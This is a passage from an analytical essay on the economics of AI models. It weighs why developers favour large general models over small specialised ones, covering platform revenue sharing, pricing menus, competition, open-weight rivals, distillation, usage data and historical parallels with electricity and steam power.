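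### Is the preference for size partly a habit?

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) argue that small models for health or education get less work than their usefulness would justify. They blame a self-reinforcing preference for size, which influences which research wins funding and attention and which problems researchers choose. They dispute that large models dominate because they are better value, and they reject the assumptions that better performance comes from greater scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They also argue that the demand for computation grows faster than performance, and that the expense concentrates power in a few companies.

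Belcak and colleagues similarly object that developers design and judge small models with the same general tests they use for large ones, although a model that only has to call tools correctly gains nothing from knowing history. A buyer who chooses by those tests will pay for ability that the job doesn't use. Tests can also give ability too little credit. The score devised by Cao and colleagues, for example, gives the most accurate model zero.

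Research habits explain what scientists publish better than they explain what firms keep buying. A company that spends millions of dollars a year on a large model has good reason to try a small one, and can measure the difference on its own work within weeks. If a company spends only a few thousand, an engineer's time would cost more than the saving, so it may reasonably keep paying for a much larger model than it needs.

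## Does selling access to a model as a platform reward size and generality?

The platform argument concerns a developer that has spent F on training a model. The developer can build its own products on the model or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive an answer. The developer may never learn what the text was for. The outside firm designs the product, finds the customers and pays most of the cost of adapting the model.

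Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and is useful in 1,000 lines of business, each of which would earn the developer $1 million after running costs. If the developer had to spend $2 million building a product for each one, it would lose money on all of them. If outside firms build the products and pay for them out of their own sales, the developer collects $1 billion, twice what the model cost to train. A model that served only one of these lines of business would make a profit only if it cost less than $1 million to train.

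The developer doesn't need to know in advance which uses will succeed. If 10,000 outside firms each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a use worth $5 million to the developer, it can expect $50 million from uses it could not have listed itself. Most of those firms would have no use to test on a narrower model.

### Scope, network effects and user data

For AI models, the evidence for economies of scope is stronger than the evidence for network effects, which people often use to explain the success of digital platforms. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of their 2023 paper, starts from the same high training cost and much lower adaptation cost as the efficiency argument, and adds a low cost for each use. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the computation that trained Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's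 output, which was probably close to the cost of running the model.

Korinek and Vipra expect very large economies of scope because the same model can edit prose, plan a holiday and check computer code. The firms OpenAI chose for early access to GPT-4 fit this view, since they included the language-teaching company Duolingo, the payment processor Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley. But Korinek and Vipra infer the savings from the cost structure rather than measuring them.

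A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as a telephone does. Korinek and Vipra think this matters much less for AI models than for earlier platforms, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. An indirect effect is possible, as with phones, where apps attract users and users attract apps. In the year after November 2023, outside developers made over 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT, some of which connected it to services such as travel planning. Korinek and Vipra suggest this may be a first step towards making ChatGPT such a platform, though the number of custom versions does not show that they attracted users. Most sales through an API have no such effect, since a hospital's patients don't benefit when a payments firm uses the same model.

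User data could give a leading developer another advantage. More users produce more records of what people ask and which answers they reject, the developer trains on those records, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but say user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if extra data loses its value quickly enough.

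Suppose quality rises with the logarithm of the number of conversations a firm has learned from. A leader that goes from 10 million to 11 million improves about a seventh as much as a follower that goes from 1 million to 2 million. If both firms' data grows by the same percentage, they improve equally and the gap stays the same. The gap widens only if the leader's data grows at a faster rate or loses value more slowly. Many business contracts also forbid the supplier to train on the customer's text, so a large part of a platform's traffic may not help improve its model.

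Korinek and Vipra describe one feedback loop that depends more on a model's ability than on its sales. A laboratory with the best internal model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the laboratory's lead may grow. This is a reason to build a very capable model even for a laboratory that sells no access to it.

### Sharing revenue with the firms that adapt the model

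A platform depends on outside firms finding it worthwhile to adapt the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, treat this as a bargain between a general developer and a specialist in some field. They first agree that the developer will receive a share δ of the revenue and the specialist the rest. The developer then brings the model to performance q₀, and the specialist raises it to q₁. In the simplest version, revenue equals q₁ and each side's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes:

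developer's profit = δq₁ − c₀q₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)q₁ − c₁(q₁ − q₀)²

Each side invests until a little more effort would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. That gives

q₀ = δ/(2c₀) and q₁ = q₀ + (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

Suppose c₀ = 1 for the developer and c₁ = 0.5 for the specialist, so that improvement is cheaper for the specialist. If the developer keeps all the revenue, it brings the model to a performance of 0.5, the specialist adds nothing, and the developer's profit is 0.25. If it keeps two-thirds, it brings the model only to 0.33, but the specialist raises performance to 0.67 and the developer's profit is 0.33, a third higher. A developer that could set the split alone would choose to keep two-thirds. It would keep all the revenue if the specialist's costs were at least as high as its own.

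Laufer and colleagues find that when there are many fields, each specialist contributes, free-rides or abstains. It contributes if its share of revenue covers the cost of entering and further investment also pays. It free-rides, selling the model as it is, if entering pays but further investment does not. It abstains if no level of investment would make the product profitable. The developer can collect revenue from both contributors and free-riders, so it doesn't need every field to have a firm willing to fine-tune.

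The same set-up provides a link between breadth and quality. If n identical fields share one general model, the developer's best choice becomes

q₀ = nδ/(2c₀).

Selling to ten fields justifies ten times the performance that selling to one would, and a hundred times the spending, because every improvement brings in revenue from all ten. This assumes that an improvement is worth as much in every field, which it rarely will be. It also leaves open how the developer achieves that performance, which could be through more parameters, better data or longer training.

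Laufer and colleagues assume that there is only one general developer, that everyone knows everyone's costs, and, unless stated otherwise, that both sides earn nothing if they fail to agree. They also assume that the two sides agree on the split before either invests. In practice, an API supplier can usually change its prices after a customer has built a product around its model, or launch a competing product. Fear of this may stop customers from investing. Korinek and Vipra suggest rules that would stop a supplier from favouring its own products over those of firms that depend on it. Having several suppliers also reduces this fear, because customers can switch.

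### How should a developer charge for uses it cannot see?

A supplier that doesn't know what its customers are doing can't charge each one what the model is worth to them. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) analyses a monopolist that has already trained its model. Each buyer has many tasks, and only the buyer knows how much accuracy on each one is worth. Buyers can improve accuracy by paying for more input tokens, more output tokens or more fine-tuning, with diminishing returns to all three.

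Under one standard formula relating tokens to accuracy, a single number, θ, summarises the values a buyer places on all its tasks. A law firm with a few valuable tasks and a retailer with many low-value ones can have the same θ, in which case the seller should offer them the same package. The seller loses little by not seeing how the tokens are used. In the paper's numerical example, a seller that can set only the total number of tokens, and not how a buyer divides them among tasks, loses about 10 per cent of its profit. A general model would be much harder to sell if its developer had to negotiate a price for every use.

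The seller's best offer is a menu of packages, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. The table shows the example for three buyers when each token costs the seller 0.125.

| Buyer's θ | Upfront fee | Price per token | Tokens bought | Average price, including the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 1.00 | 0.708 | 0.125 | 47 | 0.140 |

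The heaviest buyer pays the largest fee but gets its tokens at cost. The paper's abstract describes higher markups for more intensive users, but in its formulas the markup on each token falls as θ rises. *How should AI be priced?* (TSE Reflect, 2026), the Toulouse School of Economics' summary of the research, also says that large customers often pay a lower average price.

The seller in this example turns away everyone with θ below a third, which is 56 per cent of potential buyers. An offer cheap enough for them would also tempt customers with higher θ away from more profitable packages. A monopolist may therefore leave many small uses unserved, although the platform argument depends on revenue from many such uses. Competition would give the seller a reason to serve lower-value customers. The later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), which Bergemann and colleagues revised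 in March 2026, adds open-source rivals and finds that these rivals change both how much computation customers buy and which customers the leader serves.

The original theory takes the quality of the trained model as given, so it explains how a developer can recover money from a general model once it exists, but not how large a model to train.

### What if rivals sell nearly the same thing?

A developer recovers its training cost only if it can charge more than its running cost. If customers see two models as interchangeable, the suppliers will tend to undercut each other until the price is close to the running cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Each sale then contributes almost nothing towards the training cost, so selling to a thousand industries instead of one hardly helps.

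In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that the market was close to this point. A year earlier they had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of its rivals, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. Judging by user ratings that September, people would prefer the top model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 52 per cent of the time. Many observers thought that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. OpenAI had cut its cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in under 20 months.

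Korinek and Vipra did not expect the rapid entry and heavy losses to last indefinitely. Earlier digital markets went through years of the same, until most firms gave up and the survivors could raise prices. If each firm must spend F, and all customers together pay R above running costs, the market can support at most R/F firms. Spending on computation for the leading models had roughly tripled every year. If F triples each year while R only doubles, a market with room for 12 firms has room for eight a year later and five the year after. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether F or R will grow faster.

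Rising costs could therefore rescue the platform's profits by driving out competitors. In July 2024 the American, British and EU competition authorities also issued a joint statement raising concerns that firms could gain market power by controlling chips, data or cloud computing. The statement raised concerns about close partnerships between AI laboratories and large technology companies too.

### Switching costs

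A supplier can charge somewhat more than its rivals if switching is troublesome for customers. An API customer may need only a few lines of code to send text to a different model, but it also has to rewrite its prompts and test the results. If the switch costs S and the customer looks a year ahead, the supplier can charge a premium per token of up to S divided by the number of tokens the customer uses in a year.

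If switching costs $50,000, the largest sustainable premium is 50 cents per million tokens for a customer that uses 100 billion tokens a year, and $50 per million for one that uses a billion. Heavy users, who account for most of the traffic, are therefore the hardest to overcharge, which is another reason they receive discounts.

Breadth makes it somewhat harder for a customer to leave. A firm that uses one model for fifty jobs would have to retest fifty sets of prompts to switch completely, which is expensive. But it can move the jobs one at a time, starting with those where a rival is cheapest, or use several suppliers from the start.

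Individual users could switch chatbots within minutes, but Korinek and Vipra think user inertia makes it vastly more difficult for a competitor to attract them. Flat monthly subscriptions add to this inertia, because a user pays full price for a second one however little they use it. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards for APIs, and services that offer several suppliers' models for one fee. Both would make switching easier, so a developer would find it harder to recover F from customers who would otherwise have stayed.

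### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, limit prices even if few customers use them. Any cloud company can run such a model and charge a little more than its running cost, so a proprietary supplier can add to that price only what the difference in quality is worth to customers. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes how some people expect a few firms to take most of the market, while others expect capable open models to make running AI models a low-margin business with interchangeable products.

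Meta had good reason to give its Llama models away. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business. The first Llama was also clearly worse than the leading models, so it could hardly have attracted attention if Meta had charged for it. A firm in this position may keep releasing free models for years without recovering its training costs from them.

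A free model would strengthen the specialist's position in *Fine-Tuning Games*, because the specialist could refuse a deal and still earn something. In the example with one field, the specialist earned 0.17 when the developer took two-thirds of the revenue. If it started from a free model and kept all the revenue, it would earn at least 0.5, however poor the free model was. With ten fields sharing the paid model, the same split would give each specialist 1.17, because the general model would be ten times better. Breadth therefore helps the developer compete with a free model, but the specialist would still earn more with the free model if that model had more than a fifth of the paid one's performance. The exact threshold depends on the invented costs, but a developer has to offer specialists much better terms once they have a free alternative.

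### Can rivals copy the leader?

Distillation by rivals, of the kind Tencent used for its translator, also threatens the leader's revenue. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains how reasoning models made distillation more attractive. A worked solution contains much more information than the final answer, so a smaller model can learn a good deal from relatively few worked solutions.

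According to Martens, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 800,000 worked solutions from its own V3 model and several others, probably including OpenAI's o1. Other researchers then fine-tuned a reasoning model on only 1,000 examples in seven hours. Copying costs more than these figures suggest. The low cost that DeepSeek claimed for R1 covered only the fine-tuning, not the training of V3. A firm without a good base model still has to train one or download somebody else's.

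Martens also cites evidence that a teacher model far more capable than its student can produce a worse student, which somewhat limits how much a small rival can learn from a very large model. He still expects developers' advantages in training data to shrink quickly as models learn from each other.

How much this weakens the case for a large model depends on how long its developer stays ahead. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $100 million a month above running costs until a rival matches it. The developer breaks even if it stays ahead for ten months. If a rival catches up after six, the developer has recovered only $600 million and must earn the rest at competitive prices. The developer can try to extend its lead by hiding the model's reasoning or restricting who has access, which makes the product less useful, or by releasing new models more often, which raises its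 costs.

Martens thinks developers can escape price competition by selling more valuable services or by bundling a model with a product that already has a strong market position. Microsoft includes models in its office software, for example, and Meta uses them in its advertising business. A general model suits this strategy because one company may have dozens of products to put it in. Martens adds that specialised models can sell at premium prices, so a platform's most profitable products may be its narrower ones.

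### Selling a family of sizes

A platform needs to cover many uses, but it doesn't have to do so with one very large model. Suppose that out of every 1,000 requests, 900 are easy and worth 1 cent each to the customer, and 100 are hard and worth 20 cents each. A small model costs 0.2 cents per request and can handle only the easy ones. A large model costs 3 cents per request and can handle both. If customers pay what each answer is worth, the developer earns the following after running costs.

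| Models on sale | From easy requests | From hard requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large only | $0 | $17.00 | $17.00 |
| Small only | $7.20 | $0 | $7.20 |
| Both | $7.20 | $17.00 | $24.20 |

A developer with only the large model gives up nine-tenths of the requests, because answering them would cost more than customers would pay. A developer that also has a smaller model can serve the whole market through the same API and billing system. Bergemann and colleagues noted that, in January 2025, OpenAI charged more for its larger models and sold them alongside cheaper ones.

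The developer still has to recover the cost of the large model. If training it adds $170 million to the developer's bill, the $17 from hard requests in every 1,000 requests covers this only after 10 billion requests, a billion of them hard. Recovering the cost is easier if the developer also uses the large model to train the small one, or if some customers will sign a contract only with a supplier that can handle their hardest work. It is harder if a rival's smaller model can handle the hard requests before the developer has recovered the cost.

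## What do developers build and customers use in practice?

The leading AI companies sell general models, and even the cheapest versions accept almost any request. The companies have been less consistent about making models larger, since several of the best models of 2024 and 2025 were probably smaller, or took less computation to train, than the ones they replaced.

### How large are the leading models?

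Most companies that keep their models closed do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders estimate them. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Parameter counts had previously risen steeply, from 117 million in the first GPT model to 175 billion in GPT-3 and a widely cited 1.8 trillion in GPT-4.

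Erdil estimated the models' sizes from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second per user and charged $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. He used a model of running costs, assuming chips cost $3 an hour, and calculated that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, though he warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate for Claude is weaker. At Claude's speed and price, Anthropic might just have broken even on a model as large as GPT-4, so the lower figure depends on assuming that the company charged well above cost.

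Price is a poor measure of a model's size because it also reflects profit margins, discounts and the model's design. For example, *LARK* (2026) compared how much models cost to run when proving that small programs for graphics chips are correct. GLM 5.3, which uses 40 billion parameters for each token, read 466 million tokens per successful proof and cost $73. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which uses 16 billion, read 1,617 million and cost $39. GLM therefore cost about 6.5 times as much per token, although it used only 2.5 times as many parameters.

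Developers that publish model sizes have made their largest models bigger, but most of the added parameters are inactive for any given token. Meta's largest Llama model grew from 70 billion parameters in 2023 (Llama 2) to 405 billion in 2024 (Llama 3.1), and Llama 3.1 uses all of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi 2.6 are larger still, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

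The analyst firm Omdia says leading models' parameter counts have grown by only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, after rising more than a hundredfold in the previous two years (BizTechReports, *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up*, 2026). The 5 per cent figure depends heavily on the starting point, since GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3.

Erdil attributed the shrinkage mainly to heavy demand, which made running costs matter more, and to distillation and reasoning. He also pointed to synthetic data, which is training text written by models. A developer can use a lot of computation to produce each token of this text, which increases the total computation used in training without adding parameters. He did not expect the shrinkage to last, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. But he thought a model with 100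 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to serve, close to what a person would charge for some of the same work.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In early 2025, OpenAI tried a much more expensive model, GPT-4.5. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with GPT-4o's original $5 and $15, according to the technical notes *GPT 4.5*. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. He was speaking as an outsider, but OpenAI's next flagship did take a different course.

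Each whole-number GPT model up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 broke this pattern. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions and reason (post-training). Most had spent about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods made post-training so much more effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, the pre-training cost of a model with $2 million of post-training falls from $200 million to $20 million.

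OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because experiments on a large one take more time and computation, and because competition put it under pressure to release something soon. Lower running costs may have been another reason, though OpenAI could also have reduced those by distilling a larger model.

The saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. F, the cost of building the general model in the efficiency argument, may therefore have risen even though the final training run cost less.

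Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the illustration would become $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, and further increases would cost almost as much as scaling up the whole model. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

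In 2026 AI labs went back to releasing more expensive flagship models, and cheaper models soon followed. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 matches its Fable 5.1 on most work, and OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Both companies are comparing their own products, and Sol's lower cost does not mean it is proportionally smaller.

### Smaller versions of the same general model

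*Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes OpenAI's release of GPT-5 as a family of models with a router that chooses among them. The smaller models are called mini and nano. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one number.

| Family | Full version | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 145.6 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.1 | 148.7 | 146.2 |

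Seven months after GPT-5's release, the new mini model scored nearly as high as the old full model, and the new nano scored slightly higher than the old mini. A customer whose needs had not changed could therefore switch to the next size down. But the full model also improved, and its measured lead over mini grew from 4.4 points to 7.4. The margins of error are several points wide, so the lead may not really have grown, but the scores show no sign that the smaller models were closing the gap.

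All six are general models. OpenAI has responded to the demand for cheap AI by selling less capable general models at lower prices, rather than separate cheap models for tasks such as translation and invoices.

### What do OpenRouter's customers choose?

The fullest public record of use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

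Aubakirova and colleagues could compare use by model size only for open-weight models, which made up about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Among these, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to medium-sized models (15 to 70 billion) and larger ones. Developers kept releasing new small models, but none kept its share for long. Aubakirova and colleagues accept that total use of small models may still have risen, because customers often run them on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them.

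The next table is calculated from the study's figures for individual open and closed models. Prices are averages of what customers paid for input and output.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens used for every million on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 650,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | $0.39 | 480,000 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 350 |
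| Qwen 2, 7 billion parameters | $0.05 | 110 |

Customers made little use of either the cheapest model or the most expensive, GPT-5 Pro, though the latter was new at the time. Across all models, a price 10 per cent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, and Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that demand responds weakly to price. Better models tend to cost more, so the comparison can't establish that, or show how many customers Anthropic would have gained by halving the price of Claude.

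Customers often use general models for a narrow range of tasks. Programming and technology accounted for over 80 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent to and received from Anthropic's models. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the tokens for DeepSeek's models. Some developers have built models for these markets. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI, handled more traffic than any other reasoning model at the end of the period, and a 32-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen was the first medium-sized open model to attract much use. But writing software is broad work, and a programmer may ask the same model to read a specification, find a fault and explain the repair to a colleague.

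Counting tokens also exaggerates programming's share, because requests about code often include more than 20,000 tokens of existing text, compared with an average of about 6,000 for all requests. That share rose from about 11 per cent to over half during 2025. OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to be software developers and to be willing to switch models. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI, or fine-tunes a model on its own computers, does not appear in the data. The study is therefore much better evidence of which general models developers prefer than of how often firms choose specialised ones.

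### Cheaper answers, costlier leaders

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly while the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price any supplier charged, then fitted

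log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date.

The logit of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), accounts for points being harder to gain near 100 per cent. β₂ is the change in cost over time for models with the same score. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
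|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Repairing real software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is based on 13 observations and is consistent with no fall at all. In science, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Customers with simple needs therefore gained much less from waiting than those who wanted something close to the best.

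Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on these tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Suppose last year's best model cost $1 per task. If the cost of matching it has fallen five- to tenfold, the same quality now costs 10 to 20 cents, while this year's best model costs $3 to $18, or 15 to 180 times as much. A gap that wide strengthens the case for routers and for selling models in a range of sizes.

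Gundlach and colleagues also found that about half of the apparent progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending per test. That result comes from 53 observations of models that offered good value. Among the seven that set new records, adjusting for cost did not change the rate of progress, but seven is too few for a firm conclusion.

Older data show that the model size needed for a given level of performance fell sharply. In 2022, the smallest model to score over 60 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters could do it, and the price of that performance had fallen from about $20 to 7 cents per million tokens. Scientific American reports these figures from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of AI.

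### Will small models approach large ones?

Some of the same researchers have argued that the advantage of the largest models will eventually fade. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, call a model "meek" if someone trains or runs it on a small budget. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips, which provide 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better methods, which make each operation 2.8 times as productive. The loss, or error in predicting text, follows a scaling law:

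L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the amount of computation, adjusted for better methods. The small developer's C grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year and the leader's by 3.92 × 3.57 = 14. If both start with C₀ = 10²⁰ operations, the gap between them after t years is

1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)].

| Years | Small developer's budget | Leader's budget | Gap in loss |
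|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $1,000 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks, because each increase in computation improves the loss by less than the one before. The last budget is about as large as the world's yearly output, so the leader can't keep up this growth. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap changes little if the leader's budget stops growing after five years.

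Although the gap in loss shrinks, the small developer falls further behind in time every year. In year t it reaches the loss that the leader reached in year s, where 3.92^t = 14^s, so s ≈ 0.52t. After ten years, it has reached the level that the leader reached after about five. The argument is that being five years behind will matter less and less.

The predicted gap closes faster for customers who only want to run a model. The model size they can afford, adjusted for better methods, grows about ninefold a year until they can run the leader's model.

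The prediction holds only if small differences in loss are unimportant, which is least plausible for long tasks. If a small model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a large one 99 per cent, and nothing corrects their mistakes, the small model will complete a 50-step task 8 per cent of the time and the large one 61 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues analyse multi-step tasks and find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when there are more steps.

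They also point out that their equation assumes models learn from a fixed body of human text. With reinforcement learning and synthetic data, a leading developer could use extra computation to teach its model skills that the text doesn't contain. The equation also assumes that every developer gets better methods at the same time, but the leading laboratories keep many of theirs secret.

The paper's own evidence suggests that cheap models were catching up with the best model, but it is less certain that small ones were. On a harder version of MMLU, models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens moved much closer to the best model overall. When the researchers compared models by parameter count, the trend was unclear, and the gap may have stayed the same or widened.

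### How far behind are models that anyone can download?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January to late May, it counted back to the last date when the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's leading open model. The lag rose to six months when the open model's score had to be higher than the best model's. The average gap was 8 points on the Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the lag at three months.

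Open models may lag closed ones by more than public tests show, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily to those tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best work. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the real gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate, though part of the difference may be due to some hosting companies running open models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent lags of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in following furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index, found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, but by then the best closed model was nine points further ahead.

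These lags show that a rival can sometimes match an expensive model with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a figure it labels speculative. Grok 4 scored 147.4 when it came out in July 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 the following January with an estimated 1/86 or so as much computation. The lags do not directly test the prediction about small models, because many leading open models are very large and their developers' budgets are growing.

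Epoch AI found that in 2025 the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the leading models. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that a company can't easily keep a market advantage with a model it doesn't improve, and must either build better models or compete on services such as integration with customers' software.

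A short lead may still be valuable if the customers it attracts stay. About 40 per cent of the OpenRouter customers who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. The share was much lower among customers who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early customers had work that no previous model could do, and built their systems around the first one that could. If so, a developer has a reason to spend money building the most capable general model even when it expects a cheap equivalent within a year.

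## Did electricity and computer chips follow the same logic?

The market for general AI models is only a few years old and may still change, but electricity and computer chips have much longer histories. In both industries, a shared general product took much of the market from products made for a single use. Factories came to buy most of their power from central stations, and electronics firms began buying programmable processors instead of designing a new circuit for every product. Central stations kept their customers, but some of the largest users of processors have since gone back to chips built for one kind of work.

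### General use does not require large units

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995). They defined it as a technology that spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and cheaper, and helps the sectors that use it invent new products and processes. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared electricity and information technology in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) and concluded that the two eras were similar, although electricity spread more widely and the price of information technology was still falling very fast when they wrote.

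The definition of a general-purpose technology sets no minimum size for a unit and no limit on the number of suppliers. A small electric motor qualifies as easily as a power station, and many firms can make motors. Calling AI models a general-purpose technology therefore describes their range of uses, but does not show whether they should be very large or come from only a few laboratories.

Bresnahan later traced the benefit of such technologies to reuse. Once someone has invented a general input, others can apply it repeatedly without reinventing it, which produces economies of scale and scope. But he was describing gains to society as a whole, and the inventor may receive only a small part of them.

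### Many uses or one large use?

A market can grow because new kinds of customer appear or because existing customers buy more. *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market* (Bresnahan and Gambardella, 1998) argues that growth in the number of separate uses favours a shared general input, while growth in a single use favours an input dedicated to it.

An extended version of the efficiency argument's inequality shows why. As before, a shared tool costs F to develop and aᵢ to adapt to each use, and a dedicated one costs Fᵢ. Suppose there are n similar uses. Each needs s units of work, and each unit costs d more with the shared tool because it fits the job less well. The shared tool is cheaper overall when

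F < n × (Fᵢ − aᵢ − d × s).

The right-hand side rises with the number of uses, as long as the bracket is positive. It falls as s increases, because every unit of work incurs the cost of the poor fit.

Suppose a shared tool costs $50 million to develop (F) and a dedicated tool costs $10 million (Fᵢ). Adapting the shared tool to each use costs $1 million (aᵢ), and its poorer fit costs $1 per unit (d). A use that needs a million units then saves $8 million by sharing. Seven such uses save $56 million, which is more than the shared tool costs to develop, so it is worth building. Now suppose one of the seven grows to 20 million units. Adaptation and poor fit would cost that user $21 million, so it pays $10 million for a dedicated tool instead. The other six together save only $48 million, so the shared tool is no longer worth developing.

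The result depends heavily on d, which measures how much better a dedicated tool does the job than a shared one. If the dedicated tool is no better, even someone with a very large use has no reason to leave the shared one. Electricity and chips differ most in the size of this advantage.

### Why steam power stayed on the premises

Steam engines also had many uses, but steam power did not become a shared input for a city's factories, because nobody could send it far. A factory's engine turned metal shafts that ran below the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines and through holes in the floors to other storeys. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) gives estimates that turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The share was highest when few machines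 were working, because friction hardly changed with the load.

Steam power was expensive for small firms because large engines were far more efficient than small ones. An engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower it delivered, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could burn as little as 1.5. A hundred workshops with 10-horsepower engines would burn at least 7,000 pounds an hour, while a single 1,000-horsepower engine could deliver the same power with about 1,500. But workshops could share a large engine only if they were next to it. Some rented power from the engine's shaft along with their floor space.

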